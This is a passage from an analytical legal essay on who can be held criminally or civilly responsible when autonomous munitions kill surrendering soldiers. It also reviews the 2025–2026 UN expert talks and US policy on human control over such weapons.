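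### Convictions for killing people who surrendered

Courts do convict soldiers who kill people who have surrendered, at least when the soldier kills them in person. In January 2025, Russian troops ambushed two Ukrainian soldiers in Russia's Kursk region. The Ukrainians laid down their weapons and raised their hands, and a Russian marine, Vladimir Ivanov, shot them both. A Kyiv court sentenced him to life in prison in February 2026, according to *Russian soldier sentenced to life in prison for executing Ukrainian POWs* (Myronyshena, 2026). *Russian Marine sentenced to life for shooting Ukrainian prisoners of war* (Kravchenko) reports that the court found Ivanov knew the order to shoot was criminal and could have refused it.

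Ukraine imposed its first life sentence for killing a surrendered soldier only in November 2025. Dmitry Kurashov had shot a soldier who surrendered when Russian forces captured his dugout, according to TRT World's *Ukrainian court jails Russian soldier for life over killing of POW*. Ukrainian prosecutors were then investigating the killing of 322 soldiers who had surrendered or laid down their arms, but most suspects are beyond their reach. Courts elsewhere can sometimes help. Lisova's (2026) *Finnish appeals court sentences Russian Rusich militant to 12.5 years* reports that a Finnish court gave the Russian militant Voislav Torden a life sentence for war crimes committed against Ukrainian soldiers in 2014, though an appeals court reduced it to twelve and a half years in August 2026.

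None of these reports mentions a drone, and it is not clear that any court has yet convicted someone for killing a person who was surrendering to a drone. Ukrainian troops captured Kurashov and other Russian soldiers soon after the killing. Someone who launches an autonomous weapon from far behind the front would be much harder to catch.

### What prosecutors have to prove

Article 8(2)(b)(vi) of the Rome Statute makes it a war crime to kill or wound a combatant who has surrendered. Under the *Elements of Crimes*, which guides judges at the International Criminal Court, the accused must have killed or injured someone who was hors de combat and must have been aware of the facts that gave the victim that status. The act must also have taken place during and in connection with a war between states, and the accused must have been aware of facts showing that an armed conflict existed. In a civil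 war, prosecutors would charge the killing as murder instead.

Prosecutors could easily prove that the launcher killed the crew. The ICC treats "killed" as interchangeable with "caused death", so his distance from the vehicle does not matter. Some lawyers have asked whether a strike is the launcher's act if the weapon selected the target by itself, perhaps because of a fault. Gaeta (2024), in *Who Acts When Autonomous Weapons Strike?*, argues that it always is, even if the weapon hits something he never meant to attack. If she is right, as she seems to be, a gap in criminal responsibility can come only from what the launcher knew or intended.

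The prosecution of the launcher in version two would probably fail because the crime requires knowledge. The launcher must actually have been aware of the facts, and it is not enough that a careful person would have been. The drafters set a weaker requirement for misuse of a flag of truce, where it is enough that the accused "knew or should have known" that the use was prohibited, but those words do not appear in the crime of killing someone who has surrendered. A launcher can therefore violate Article 41, which protects people whose surrender he "should" have recognised, without being guilty of this crime.

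Judges may infer what a defendant knew from the circumstances, so prosecutors don't need a confession. A soldier who shoots two men at close range while their hands are raised will struggle to claim that he did not know they were surrendering.

Article 85(3)(e) of *Additional Protocol I of 1977* contains a similar crime, which is committed by wilfully making a person the object of attack "in the knowledge that he is *hors de combat*" and so causing death or serious injury. The words "object of attack" support the defence that the launcher attacked only the vehicle. That defence is weaker under the Rome Statute, which requires only that the launcher killed or injured the people who had surrendered. According to a commentary quoted by the Case Matrix Network, which collects legal material on war crimes, prosecutors need not prove any particular signal of surrender if the attacker knew that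 the victim was out of the fight. So a launcher who had read a cardboard sign asking to surrender could not use the fact that nobody had raised their hands as a defence.

Denying quarter may be hard to charge in version two, even though the crime does not depend on what the launcher knew about this crew. A person commits it only by declaring or ordering that there shall be no survivors, either to threaten the enemy or to conduct hostilities on that basis. According to the ICC, the declaration or order must also be directed at subordinate forces over which that person has effective command or control. It is not obvious that setting a munition's target profile counts as giving an order, or that a munition counts as a subordinate force.

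A commander who told his operators to use these munitions so that nobody could surrender would, in effect, have ordered that there be no survivors. A commander who chose them because they were cheap, and wished they could recognise surrender, probably would not have given such an order. Article 40 also bans conducting hostilities on the basis that there shall be no survivors, so an army might break that ban without anyone being guilty of the crime.

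### Whether knowingly running a risk is enough

Article 30 of the Rome Statute requires "intent and knowledge" for every crime unless the law provides otherwise. A person intends a consequence if he means to cause it or is aware that it will occur in the ordinary course of events. He knows of a circumstance if he is aware that it exists.

Lawyers distinguish several states of mind that could apply to a person who launches an autonomous weapon. He has direct intent if he wants to kill people who have surrendered, and indirect intent if he does not want this but is practically certain it will happen. He is reckless if he foresees the risk and takes it without justification. Many European legal systems use a related idea, *dolus eventualis*, which covers someone who foresees a result and accepts or reconciles himself to it. He is negligent if he should have foreseen the danger but did not.

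The international tribunal for the former Yugoslavia accepted recklessness as sufficient for the crime of attacking civilians. Bo and colleagues cite its judgments against Pavle Strugar, a general in the Yugoslav army, and Radovan Karadžić, the wartime leader of the Bosnian Serbs. In the Red Cross commentary on Article 85, "wilfully" likewise includes recklessness but not ordinary negligence.

The ICC has moved the other way. In 2007, the judges who sent the Congolese militia leader Thomas Lubanga to trial held that Article 30 covered *dolus eventualis*. In 2009, the judges who confirmed charges against Jean-Pierre Bemba, another Congolese leader, rejected that reading, and so did Lubanga's trial judges in 2012. Many scholars also think Article 30 excludes recklessness. Bo and colleagues report a remaining dispute over whether the word "intentionally" in the definition of the crime of attacking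 civilians sets a different standard.

Winning that dispute would help prosecutors less when the victims had surrendered. The Yugoslav tribunal's rulings on recklessness concerned attacks on civilians. Article 85(3)(e) requires the attacker to act wilfully and to know that the victim is out of the fight, so including recklessness in "wilfully" does not remove the need for knowledge. The Rome Statute's crime of killing a surrendered soldier does not contain the word "intentionally", but it does require awareness of the facts. Prosecutors would have to argue that knowing there was a serious risk that the victims had surrendered amounts to knowing that they had, which stretches the ordinary meaning of "knowing".

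National law may be stricter. According to Bo and colleagues, states can accept *dolus eventualis* in their own courts, and some punish certain war crimes committed through negligence. Others treat careless use of a weapon as a disciplinary matter.

### Three launchers

Suppose the person launching the munition watches the crew reverse the turret, climb out and raise their hands, and then releases it. He knows that they have surrendered and he causes their deaths. He is guilty under the Rome Statute, and almost certainly under Article 85(3)(e) too, even though the munition is autonomous.

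The case is harder if he launched while they were still fighting, saw them surrender a minute later, and chose not to press the abort button. Opinio Juris' *Three Individual Criminal Responsibility Gaps with Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2022) points out that failing to verify a target or suspend an attack is not itself a crime under either treaty. Prosecutors would have to argue that he killed the crew by omission.

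Most national criminal laws allow a conviction for failing to act when the accused had a duty to act, as with a parent who lets a child starve. Article 86 of *Additional Protocol I of 1977* also requires states to repress grave breaches that result from a failure to act when under a duty to do so. The Rome Statute has no general rule about omissions because, according to a note in the Case Matrix Network's collection, delegations could not agree on one, though they did not intend to exclude omissions. The person who launched the weapon should be guilty, since he knew about the surrender and could easily have stopped the strike, but a defence lawyer at the ICC could credibly argue that the Statute does not cover his failure to act.

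**A launcher who knew that the munition fails to recognise half of all surrenders** knew of a risk, but not of any actual surrender. In the earlier risk model, an encounter after ten hours had about a 3 per cent chance of ending in a strike on a surrendered crew. Knowing of a risk that small falls far short of being aware that such a strike "will occur", so the ICC would very probably acquit him. He would probably also escape liability under Article 85(3)(e), however reckless he was.

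It would be different if he had heard that a garrison in the search area was already flying white flags, because he would then know that people there had surrendered and that the munition would attack about half of those it found. He also should not escape conviction by refusing to look at a drone picture because he suspected what it showed. Many legal systems treat such deliberate ignorance as knowledge, though it is unclear how far the ICC would.

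An official who approves hundreds of such searches may be in more legal danger than someone who launches one. In an earlier example, a ministry that approved 500 searches could be almost certain that at least one would end with an attack on a surrendered crew. A prosecutor could argue that the official was therefore aware that such deaths would occur in the ordinary course of events, even without knowing who would die, just as someone who plants a bomb on an airliner knows that passengers will die without knowing their names.

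This argument could lead courts to convict too many people. A general who directs artillery for two years can also be practically certain that some shells will kill soldiers who have just surrendered. Judges would probably hold that the official must know of an existing surrender, and that statistical certainty about future ones is not enough. They might be more willing to convict if the official had rejected an easy way to prevent most of the deaths, but the treaties do not make that the test.

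Suppose the manual stated that the munition breaks off its attack when a crew climbs out. If the person who launched it believed this, he did not know that it would attack people who had surrendered. Under Article 32 of the Rome Statute, a mistake of fact is a defence when it negates the mental element of the crime, even if the mistake was unreasonable. He might still face discipline if he ignored obvious signs that the manual was wrong.

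He might also face an ordinary criminal charge. Bo and colleagues cite the United States as a country whose ordinary laws on negligent death or injury could cover some conduct in war. Lawful combatants are normally immune from prosecution for killing, but only for acts that comply strictly with the law of war. Someone who carelessly launches a weapon could therefore be guilty of a lesser offence at home even if he is not guilty of any crime in The Hague, though this would probably be unusual.

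### Programmers

A programmer could in theory be guilty of assisting the launcher's war crime. Under Article 25(3)(c) of the Rome Statute, a person is guilty if he "aids, abets or otherwise assists" a crime, which includes providing the means to commit it. Bo and colleagues think this charge is more suitable than one of committing the crime directly, because someone can assist from far away and long beforehand.

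The programmer's work also has to be connected with an armed conflict. Gaeta thinks this will usually rule out a war crime, because programmers normally work in peacetime and not for any particular war. The argument fits an engineer who set the munition's abort threshold five years before the fighting began, but it is much weaker for one who sends updates to munitions during the war after reading reports of how they performed the previous week.

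Marta Bo argues, as Gaeta notes, that programmers can keep significant control over a weapon while someone else is using it, because they partly decide how it will behave after activation. On this view, they could be responsible if they were able to understand and foresee the risk of a crime. Bo seems right about control, but her argument does not solve the problem of timing for someone who finished work before the war, and foreseeing a risk may not satisfy the mental element.

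To convict the programmer of assisting a crime, prosecutors would have to show that the programmer's work had a substantial effect on the crime and that the programmer knew the work would help somebody commit it. The Rome Statute is stricter, because it requires the programmer to act "for the purpose of facilitating" the crime. Lawyers disagree about what "purpose" adds to knowledge. An engineer who disliked the permissive threshold but coded it to keep a job would probably lack the required purpose.

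Another obstacle is that a person can assist a crime only if somebody commits or attempts one. If the launcher is innocent because he knew only of a risk, the programmer has not assisted a crime. If the programmer deliberately hid the fact that the munition attacks people who surrender, so that innocent launchers would kill them, prosecutors could try using Article 25(3)(a) instead. It covers committing a crime through another person, whether or not that person is guilty. Prosecutors would still have to prove intent and knowledge, so it would not cover a programmer who was merely careless.

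Gaeta mentions one more possibility, which she says needs further study. The duty to review new weapons under Article 36 binds states, but lawyers might interpret it as also binding the individuals who develop and acquire such weapons. Someone who seriously violated that duty could then be criminally responsible for failing to determine whether the weapon was illegal. This would cover an official who approved the munition without asking whether it could detect surrender, but courts that punished him without clear legislation would be creating a new crime.

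### Superiors

A superior who orders an attack on a crew he knows has surrendered is criminally responsible for giving that order. Command responsibility is a separate doctrine, under which a commander can be guilty of failing to prevent or punish crimes by people under his command. Article 28 of the Rome Statute applies it to a military commander who knew, or "should have known", that his forces were committing or about to commit crimes, and who failed to take all necessary and reasonable measures within his power to prevent or punish them.

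Because command responsibility covers commanders who "should have known" of a crime, it seems to offer a way to hold someone responsible when the person who launched the weapon lacked the required knowledge. Bo and colleagues report one view that a commander's relationship to an autonomous weapon resembles his relationship to a soldier. On that view, a commander might be guilty because he should have known that his munitions were about to attack people who had surrendered.

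The opposing view, that a commander is responsible only when a human subordinate commits an offence, is more persuasive. A munition cannot commit the crime of killing a surrendered soldier, because it is not aware of anything and the Rome Statute covers only natural persons. The states discussing autonomous weapons at the United Nations have also agreed that nobody can transfer accountability to a machine. And a commander's duty to punish offenders makes little sense when applied to a munition that has already exploded.

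Treating the munition as a subordinate would not help in version two anyway, because a commander must have effective control over a subordinate. Bo and colleagues cite the view that effective control of an autonomous weapon requires monitoring it constantly in real time and being able to change its instructions or abort its mission. Nobody could contact the munition in version two. The doctrine would therefore apply best to weapons that commanders can supervise, and would not cover those they cannot recall after release.

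Command responsibility can still apply to a superior whose human subordinates commit crimes with autonomous weapons. Suppose a subordinate knowingly launches autonomous munitions at people who have surrendered, and his commander receives videos of the strikes but never watches them. The Yugoslav tribunal required the commander to have information that put him on notice of the crimes, and the videos probably did. Under the Rome Statute, prosecutors could also argue that he would have learned of the crimes if he had done his job.

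But if the person who launched the weapon knew only of a risk and so committed no war crime, the commander has no crime to prevent or punish. The lower standard applies only to the commander's knowledge of a subordinate's crime, so it can't make up for the knowledge the subordinate lacked. Spadaro, an international lawyer at Utrecht University, thinks understanding the limits of command responsibility should guide discussions about how much control people keep over these weapons.

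In 2025, Bo returned to these problems in *Countering the Humans vs AWS Narrative and the Inevitable Accountability Gaps*. She argues that errors will usually come from a series of linked mistakes by people and machines, and that lawyers should seek accountability for the errors of the whole system. She thinks this will require rethinking the main pillars of the law of war crimes. Her account describes modern targeting well, but criminal courts convict individuals. It would be unfair to give one person a long sentence for the combined small mistakes of twenty people, but a state can be held responsible for all of them.

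### Why a state can be responsible when nobody is guilty

A state is responsible when conduct attributable to it violates one of its international obligations. There is generally no need to prove that anyone intended the violation. Under Article 91 of *Additional Protocol I of 1977*, a party to a war that violates the Protocol must pay compensation "if the case demands", and is responsible for everything that members of its armed forces do.

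The rules for attributing conduct to a state are mostly in articles that the International Law Commission, a United Nations body of legal experts, adopted in 2001. Under these rules, soldiers act for the state even when they exceed their authority or disobey instructions. So if the person who launched the weapon ordered a ten-hour search when the manual allowed five minutes, his state could not avoid responsibility by pointing to the manual.

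A state might argue instead that a software fault, not a person, caused the strike. Gaeta considers attribution to the state "unquestionable" even when the user did not intend what the weapon did. She warns that it could otherwise become practically impossible to establish that states had broken the law in combat. Her conclusion is surely right for the munition, because using it was an act of the armed forces.

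According to Bo and colleagues, a private company's conduct is attributable to the state only if the company acted on the state's instructions or under its direction or control, or if the state adopted the conduct as its own. Even without attribution, a state bound by Article 36 would be responsible for its own failure if it bought the munition without a proper review. A state that supplied the munition to an ally might also be responsible if it knew the ally would use it unlawfully, though lawyers disagree about whether the supplier must also have intended to help.

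Proving that the strike violated an obligation is harder than attributing it to the state. In version two, the families' government could argue that the army did not do everything feasible to verify the target, or that it "should" have recognised the crew's surrender. Failing to take precautions is not a war crime, but it is enough to make the state responsible. The government would not have to show which officer or engineer made the decisive mistake.

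In version one, the person who launched the weapon checked the target, and the crew surrendered too late for him to stop the strike, so there may have been no violation. Under the stricter reading of Article 41, however, the test is what a soldier at the weapon's location would have seen. The state would then owe compensation even though nobody was to blame for the strike. But the same reasoning might apply to late surrenders under artillery fire, and few armies would agree to pay for those.

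### Why families seldom recover

The state that violated the law normally owes compensation to another state, not directly to the victims. The crew's families therefore depend on their own government to claim it, and that government may have lost the war, may want better relations with its former enemy, or may give up its claims in a peace treaty.

Families who sue the foreign state in their own country's courts usually face state immunity, the rule that one country's courts may not judge another country's official acts. In 2012, the International Court of Justice held that Italy had violated this rule by letting people sue Germany for crimes its forces committed in the Second World War. Some claimants were Italian soldiers whom Germany had captured, denied prisoner-of-war status and used as forced labour. The court did not think the seriousness of the crimes removed the immunity.

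Ivanov's case shows that a family may win compensation in court and never receive it. The former wife of one of the soldiers he killed asked for 100 million hryvnias for herself and their fourteen-year-old son. Kravchenko reports that the court awarded the son 50 million (more than $1 million) and ordered Ivanov and the Russian government to pay it jointly, though Myronyshena mentions only Ivanov. As a rifleman serving a life sentence, Ivanov is unlikely to have the money, and the Russian government probably won't pay.

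Suing in the attacker's own courts may be no easier. The United States lets people sue it for many kinds of negligence, but not over its forces' combat activities in wartime. In 1988, the crew of the American warship *Vincennes* mistook an Iranian airliner for a fighter and shot it down, killing all 290 people aboard. Families sued the government and the makers of the ship's weapons systems. A federal appeals court rejected both sets of claims in *Koohi v. United States* (1992). In a 1996 settlement with Iran, the United States agreed to pay $61.8 million for the Iranians killed but did not admit legal liability.

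States sometimes create a special body to decide claims, which can in principle award compensation for what an enemy did to soldiers. After the war between Eritrea and Ethiopia, a claims commission awarded more than $160 million to each side, partly for the mistreatment of prisoners of war. Such commissions are rare, though, and neither country appears to have paid.

### War torts

In 2016, the American legal scholar Rebecca Crootof argued that autonomous weapons could cause what looks like a war crime without anyone acting intentionally or recklessly, so nobody would be criminally liable. To make states pay more often, she proposed holding them accountable for "war torts", meaning serious violations of the law of war that give rise to state responsibility. A tort is a civil wrong for which the wrongdoer has to compensate the victim. She compared the situation to the Industrial Revolution,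 when dangerous new machines led courts to develop modern accident law.

Under the proposal, compensation does not depend on finding a guilty individual, which is useful in version two. The families would not have to prove what the person who launched the weapon knew at 06:00, or which engineer left surrender out of the specification. The state also chose the weapon and has the test results, so it is better able than the families to know how often such strikes happen and to prevent them.

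The effect of a war tort on weapon design would depend on the amount of compensation. Suppose a better camera adds $10,000 to the price of each munition and lowers the chance that a launch kills a surrendered crew from 2 per cent to 1 per cent. Sparing one crew then costs $1 million on average. A ministry that cared only about money would leave the camera out if it had to pay $200,000 for each member of a three-person crew, but would fit it if it had to pay $500,000. These figures are invented, but they show that if compensation is low, a ministry could find it cheaper to pay for the deaths of people who surrender than to prevent them. That is a good reason to retain criminal liability for those who act knowingly.

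Crootof's proposal would also require states to agree to compensate their enemies, and to accept a court or commission that could make them pay. Governments that have not agreed on how to review an autonomous weapon seem unlikely to do this soon. In 2022, she extended the idea to lawful attacks, but this broader version concerns harm to civilians, so it would not help a tank crew. The 2016 version is more promising for them, though someone would still have to establish that the strike violated the law.

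### Suing the manufacturer

If the state will not pay, the families might sue the company that made the munition, but the US Supreme Court gave military suppliers a strong defence against such claims in *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988). David Boyle, a Marine helicopter co-pilot, drowned when his helicopter crashed into the sea off Virginia. His father argued that the manufacturer had designed the escape hatch badly, because it opened outwards and the water pressure held it shut.

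By five votes to four, the court held that a manufacturer is not liable under state law for a design defect in military equipment if three conditions hold:

1. The government approved reasonably precise specifications.
2. The equipment conformed to them.
3. The manufacturer warned the government about dangers that it knew of and the government did not.

The court wanted to protect the government's freedom to choose military designs. If people could sue manufacturers over those choices, companies would raise their prices and the government would end up paying.

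The third condition gives companies a reason to disclose what their weapons cannot do. A company would probably have a defence if it built the munition exactly as ordered and told the ministry that it fails to detect half of all surrenders, but it would have none if it hid the test results. The defence is also weaker if the government never considered the feature. The court gave the example of an official who orders standard helicopters by model number and so has not really chosen which way the hatch opens. Similarly, a ministry that bought the munition from a catalogue, without specifying anything about crews, has arguably not chosen to leave out the detection of surrender.

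Even without this defence, the company might not be liable to the crew's families. Boyle was an American serviceman, while the crew were enemy soldiers in a war, and the decision in *Koohi* suggests that an American court would reject their families' claims for that reason alone. Courts in other countries do not have to follow either decision. Still, state immunity could block a family's claim against the state, and the company could be protected because it was supplying a state.

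### Who could be guilty and who could pay

| | Criminal guilt | Compensation |
|---|---|---|
| **Launcher** | Guilty if he knew of the surrender and then attacked. Disputed if he saw it after launch and did not abort. Probably not guilty of a war crime if he knew only of a risk, or was misinformed. | A court may order him to pay, as in Ivanov's case, but he will seldom have enough money. |
| **Designer** | Possible for someone who knowingly helps a launcher commit the crime, although the ICC also requires a purpose of facilitating it. Unlikely for peacetime work or carelessness. | Families could try to sue the company. In the United States, the contractor defence and the rule against combat claims will usually stop them. |
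| **Superior** | Guilty if he orders an attack on people he knows have surrendered, or fails to prevent or punish a human subordinate's crime that he knew or should have known about. Probably not guilty under command responsibility if only the machine "disobeyed". | Rarely pays personally. His state is responsible for what he did. |
| **State** | None, because the Rome Statute covers only natural persons. | Owes compensation if the strike violated the law, even if no individual is guilty. Families can seldom enforce this themselves. |

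## Rules meant to keep a person answerable for each strike

Since courts will seldom convict anyone for a strike like the one in version two, another approach is to restrict the weapon in advance, so that the person who launches it can still check for surrender and has no excuse for failing to. States have discussed such rules at the United Nations for more than a decade.

### What each limit would do

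A weapon is likely to strike roughly *n* × *p* × *m* surrendered crews, where *n* is the number of crews it encounters, *p* is the chance that a crew has surrendered, and *m* is the chance that the weapon attacks a surrendered crew. For the munition in version two, *m* is 1.

| Rule | What it reduces | Main military cost |
|---|---|---|
| Shorter search | *p*, because crews have less time to surrender after the launcher's check | The munition cannot wait for a target to appear |
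| Smaller area | *n* | The army must already know roughly where the enemy is |
| Fewer strikes per authorisation | The number of crews killed before somebody looks at the results | Delays, and a need for communications |
| Fewer types of target | *p*, if the remaining targets have nobody aboard | Most enemy forces become off limits |
| Supervision with power to abort | *m*, if the supervisor notices the surrender in time | Staff, and a radio link that the enemy can jam |
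| Self-deactivation | The chance that the search outlasts its planned end | Unused munitions are lost |

At the surrender rates assumed earlier, cutting the search from ten hours to half an hour lowers *p* from 6.2 per cent to about 0.5 per cent. An army that wanted to close a road all day would then need twenty munitions, one after another, instead of one. A time limit does little to protect crews who surrendered before the launch, unless somebody checks the area first.

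A smaller area makes that check easier. If 30 crews are spread evenly over the hundred square kilometres in version two, one square kilometre contains 0.3 crews on average, and a single drone might be able to view all of it just before the launch. The easier check probably matters more than the reduction in *n* itself.

Limiting the number of strikes matters most when a whole unit surrenders together. Suppose 20 crews have surrendered and a drone with 20 missiles finds them. If the drone needs new permission after three strikes, it can kill at most three crews before a person has the chance to check. An army could get around a per-weapon limit by sending 20 munitions with one warhead each, so the limit has to apply to the whole operation.

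If nobody responds, a weapon that needs human permission for every strike holds its fire, while one that a supervisor can only abort attacks the crew even if they have surrendered. A supervisor who catches nine surrenders in ten would lower the chance that an encounter after ten hours ends in a wrongful strike from 6.2 per cent to 0.6 per cent, but one who catches two in ten would lower it only to 5 per cent.

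### The United Nations text

The talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that restricts weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. A group of government experts spent 2024 to 2026 drafting elements of a possible agreement. The group's December 2025 draft, *Rolling text* (GGE on LAWS, 2025), would forbid using an autonomous weapon if its effects in an attack "cannot be anticipated and limited" as the law of war requires. It also calls for states to ensure "context-appropriate human judgement and control", partly by restricting the types of target, the duration, the area and the number of engagements.

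The draft specifically forbids making civilians the object of an attack, but it never mentions surrender or people who are hors de combat. Soldiers who have surrendered are still protected, because the draft requires every use to comply with the law of war. But an officer who used the draft as a checklist could approve the search in version two without asking what would happen if a crew surrendered.

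The munition might do quite well on that checklist. It attacks one type of target, within a fixed area, for ten hours, with one warhead, and the draft sets no maximum time or area. The draft says states should ensure that a weapon can be deactivated in time "and/or" that it can destroy or deactivate itself, so a munition that nobody can recall might pass if it switches itself off at the end of the day. The best objection to version two would be that its effects were not limited as the law requires, because the launcher could foresee that some crews would surrender and had no way to spare them.

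The draft would do more about the learning drones, which stopped recognising surrender after the enemy put mannequins on tanks. It would have states ensure that a weapon cannot significantly change its mission parameters, including through real-time machine learning, without human intervention. In the final week of talks, Israel proposed forbidding only changes that would violate the law of war. That would allow harmless updates, but an army might not discover that a change was unlawful until the drones had attacked a surrendered crew.

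Under the draft, states and individuals remain responsible for their decisions about these weapons, "since responsibility and accountability cannot be transferred to machines". Stop Killer Robots' *Box V* (2026), a statement to the experts by a coalition that campaigns for a treaty, welcomed this sentence. The sentence rules out blaming the munition but does not establish that a person is to blame for every strike. Another provision may help the crew's families more, because it requires states to have effective procedures for investigating and reporting possible violations.

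The experts adopted their final report by consensus on 4 September 2026. According to Human Rights Watch's *UN talks on killer robots ends with calls for negotiations growing* (2026), the report still affirms that complying with international law requires human control and judgement. But Russia, the United States and others insisted on changes that weakened the text. The final version no longer refers to design and development, ethical considerations, or predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability.

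Some of these losses matter for deciding who is responsible. An investigator needs traceability to find out whether a crew died because of the launch order, the designer's threshold or a faulty sensor. Rules that mention only the use of a weapon direct attention to the person who launched it, even when someone else made the important mistake years before he received it.

The later changes do not seem to have added anything about surrender. In a United Nations transcript of 3 September, the chair goes through the main changes in the revised draft, and none concerns surrender. Human Rights Watch does not mention such an addition to the final report either.

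The chair also explained that the text covers only weapons that can make their own selection within a class of targets. In the United Nations transcript of the last day, he distinguished such a class from a group of targets that the attackers have picked out themselves, such as a particular formation. Coverage depends on what a weapon can do, not on how someone uses it in a particular attack. The munition should therefore be covered in both versions of the vehicle case, even though the launcher in version one was watching the only vehicle the munition could strike.

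### Whether control must last until the strike

The experts disagreed about how long a person must be able to influence the weapon. Ireland proposed that people must remain able to give effect to their judgement "throughout the operation of the system". The United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), an automatic transcript of one afternoon's debate, records Singapore's objection that this "seems to contradict the very notion of autonomy". Singapore added that the requirement would be impossible in practice, for example in air defence, where a threat may arrive within seconds and nobody has time to intervene.

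Norway replied that the proposal did not require constant direct control. It read the proposal to mean that if the law requires someone to make a judgement at a certain time, that person must be able to apply the judgement to the weapon then. Norway also objected that a draft by the chair seemed to treat a judgement before activation as always sufficient, even though circumstances can change and require a new one.

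Norway's argument is stronger, because a munition can choose which vehicle to attack while a person keeps the power to call it off. The power to abort therefore does not make the munition any less autonomous under the usual definition. Singapore's example is also unusually favourable to its case, because air defences mostly shoot at missiles and drones, which have nobody aboard to surrender. In version two, the launcher had ten hours to intervene but no way to contact the munition.

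Norway's reply still does not settle when the law requires a new judgement. Norway relied on the duty of constant care in Article 57, but that duty protects civilians. To protect a tank crew, Norway would have to rely on the ban on attacking people who have surrendered.

Finland raised a more practical difficulty. Every weapon has a point after which nobody can abort the attack. If "throughout" meant until the moment of impact, the rule would forbid artillery shells and the munition in version one. A more workable rule would require somebody to check the target shortly before the point of no return, which came three minutes before the strike in version one and at launch, ten hours before the strike, in version two. Finland pointed out that an autonomous weapon could still abort by itself after that point, but this helps a surrendered crew only if the weapon's software recognises the surrender.

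Pakistan distinguished between care and capacity. Care is a standard of conduct, so a commander who planned the search diligently would meet it whatever the munition could do. Capacity is the actual ability to constrain the weapon. In version two, the crew would have died even if the commander had planned carefully, chosen the area thoughtfully and read the whole manual.

States disagreed even about the limits on time and area. Denmark welcomed the deletion of the limit on the number of engagements, while Norway, Nigeria and the ICRC wanted that limit restored. China found the references to scale, duration and area too restrictive and wanted to keep only the types of target. The ICRC pointed out that the measure was already mild, because it required only that users be able to limit these things. A user who could have chosen a one-hour search but chose ten hours might therefore satisfy it.

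In the same debate, China mentioned that some small autonomous weapons deactivate when they lose their connection. This would solve one problem with supervision, because a broken link would save the crew. But the enemy could then defeat every such munition by jamming it, so an army that expects jamming will be tempted to let the weapon attack without supervision.

### A ban on weapons aimed at people

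The ICRC considers the experts' text a good enough basis for negotiating a treaty, but wants two additions. One would ban autonomous weapons that are triggered by a person's presence, proximity or contact, or whose target profile otherwise represents people. The other would restrict autonomous weapons to targeting objects that are military by nature. The December draft included a limit to military objects, and its removal is one of the ICRC's main complaints about the July 2026 version.

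The ban would greatly help infantry. Without weapons that hunt people, soldiers would not have to rely on a weapon's software to recognise their surrender. The ban would also remove most of the cases in which surrender is hardest to recognise, such as fighting in cities and jungles. Because it would apply to a type of weapon, a reviewer could enforce it before anyone launched one.

It would not have saved the crew in the vehicle case. The munition's target profile represents a military vehicle, so the search in version two complies with both additions.

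The ban also needs careful wording. Suppose the designers changed the target profile so that the munition attacked only vehicles with nobody standing on top. A hostile lawyer might argue that this profile "represents" people and is therefore banned. That would be perverse, because the munition would detect people only to avoid attacking them. The treaty could avoid the problem by stating that the ban does not cover sensors that can only prevent a strike.

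To protect crews, a treaty would need a further rule for objects with people aboard. It could require that the weapon recognise the usual signs of surrender, or that a person check the target shortly before the attack can no longer be stopped. Either rule would forbid version two and allow version one. A considerable drawback is that it would also rule out most long searches for tanks and ships behind enemy lines.

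### What states agreed in November 2026

The treaty's members met in Geneva from 16 to 20 November 2026 to decide what to do with the experts' work, and finished early on the 21st. Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*, citing Reuters, reports that Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had proposed formal negotiations on a binding treaty. Around 100 countries supported binding rules fairly soon. The United States, Russia and Israel opposed the proposal, and any one country could have blocked it because the members decide by consensus.

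The expert group received a mandate for 2027 and 2028. According to Anews, it will develop an instrument on how the law of war applies to autonomous weapons, and in 2028 it will recommend whether to make it legally binding. The members settled on the word "develop" because some delegations would not accept "negotiate", the conference's president explains in Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*.

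Russia's delegate had told a preparatory meeting in September that there was no convincing case for new restrictions and that each state should choose its own methods of human control, according to the United Nations transcript *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. Austria warned at the same meeting that another mandate for discussion would not settle the remaining disputes.

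The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called the November outcome a "significant achievement" and said a binding treaty was still possible. The ICRC regretted a missed opportunity and, Anews reports, urged states to act on a resolution that 163 of them had supported in a UN General Assembly committee in October. The General Assembly does not need consensus, so supporters could negotiate a treaty there. But a treaty without the United States, Russia and Israel would not bind some of the armies most likely to use these weapons.

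Until at least 2028, then, the limits on time, area and supervision will mostly be whatever each state sets for itself.

### The American directive

The best-known national policy is the US Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, last reissued in January 2023. It requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but this does not mean that a person must approve each strike. The directive also requires a weapon to finish its attacks within a time and area consistent with the commander's intentions or, if it cannot, to stop or request further instructions.

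These limits would prevent a failed timer from letting a munition search for a second day. But they depend on what the commander intended, and in version two the munition did exactly what he intended, which was to search a hundred square kilometres for ten hours. The directive also requires him to follow the law of war, but what that law requires of someone who cannot see the target is disputed.

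The policy may be changing. *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report published by NDTV, describes a targeting doctrine approved in April 2026 that anticipates "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions and that the department's AI does not select or strike targets autonomously. The two statements are compatible if the official was describing only current practice.

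A presidential memorandum in early June gave the Pentagon 90 days to update its policy on autonomy in weapons, according to Formosa Deportiva's *El Pentágono ve un papel más amplio para la IA*, a Spanish version of the story. That deadline fell in early September, so newer wording may have replaced the 2023 text. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, thinks the definitions also need updating, because nobody can agree on what "autonomous weapons" means.

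### Responsible or only present

"Human monitoring" could describe a supervisor who regularly stops bad strikes or one who watches a screen and never intervenes. If each check takes ten seconds, one supervisor can check six strikes a minute. If 20 munitions attack in the same minute, 14 strike unchecked. Although the supervisor was present for all 20, it would be unfair to blame him for those 14. The commander who gave him 20 munitions to watch is a better candidate for blame.

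Nir Douer and Joachim Meyer, two researchers at Tel Aviv University, proposed a way to measure the difference in 2018. Their responsibility quantification model uses entropy, which measures in bits how uncertain an outcome is. If *Z* is the outcome and *A* is everything the automation detected and recommended, the human's share of responsibility is

H(*Z* | *A*) / H(*Z*)

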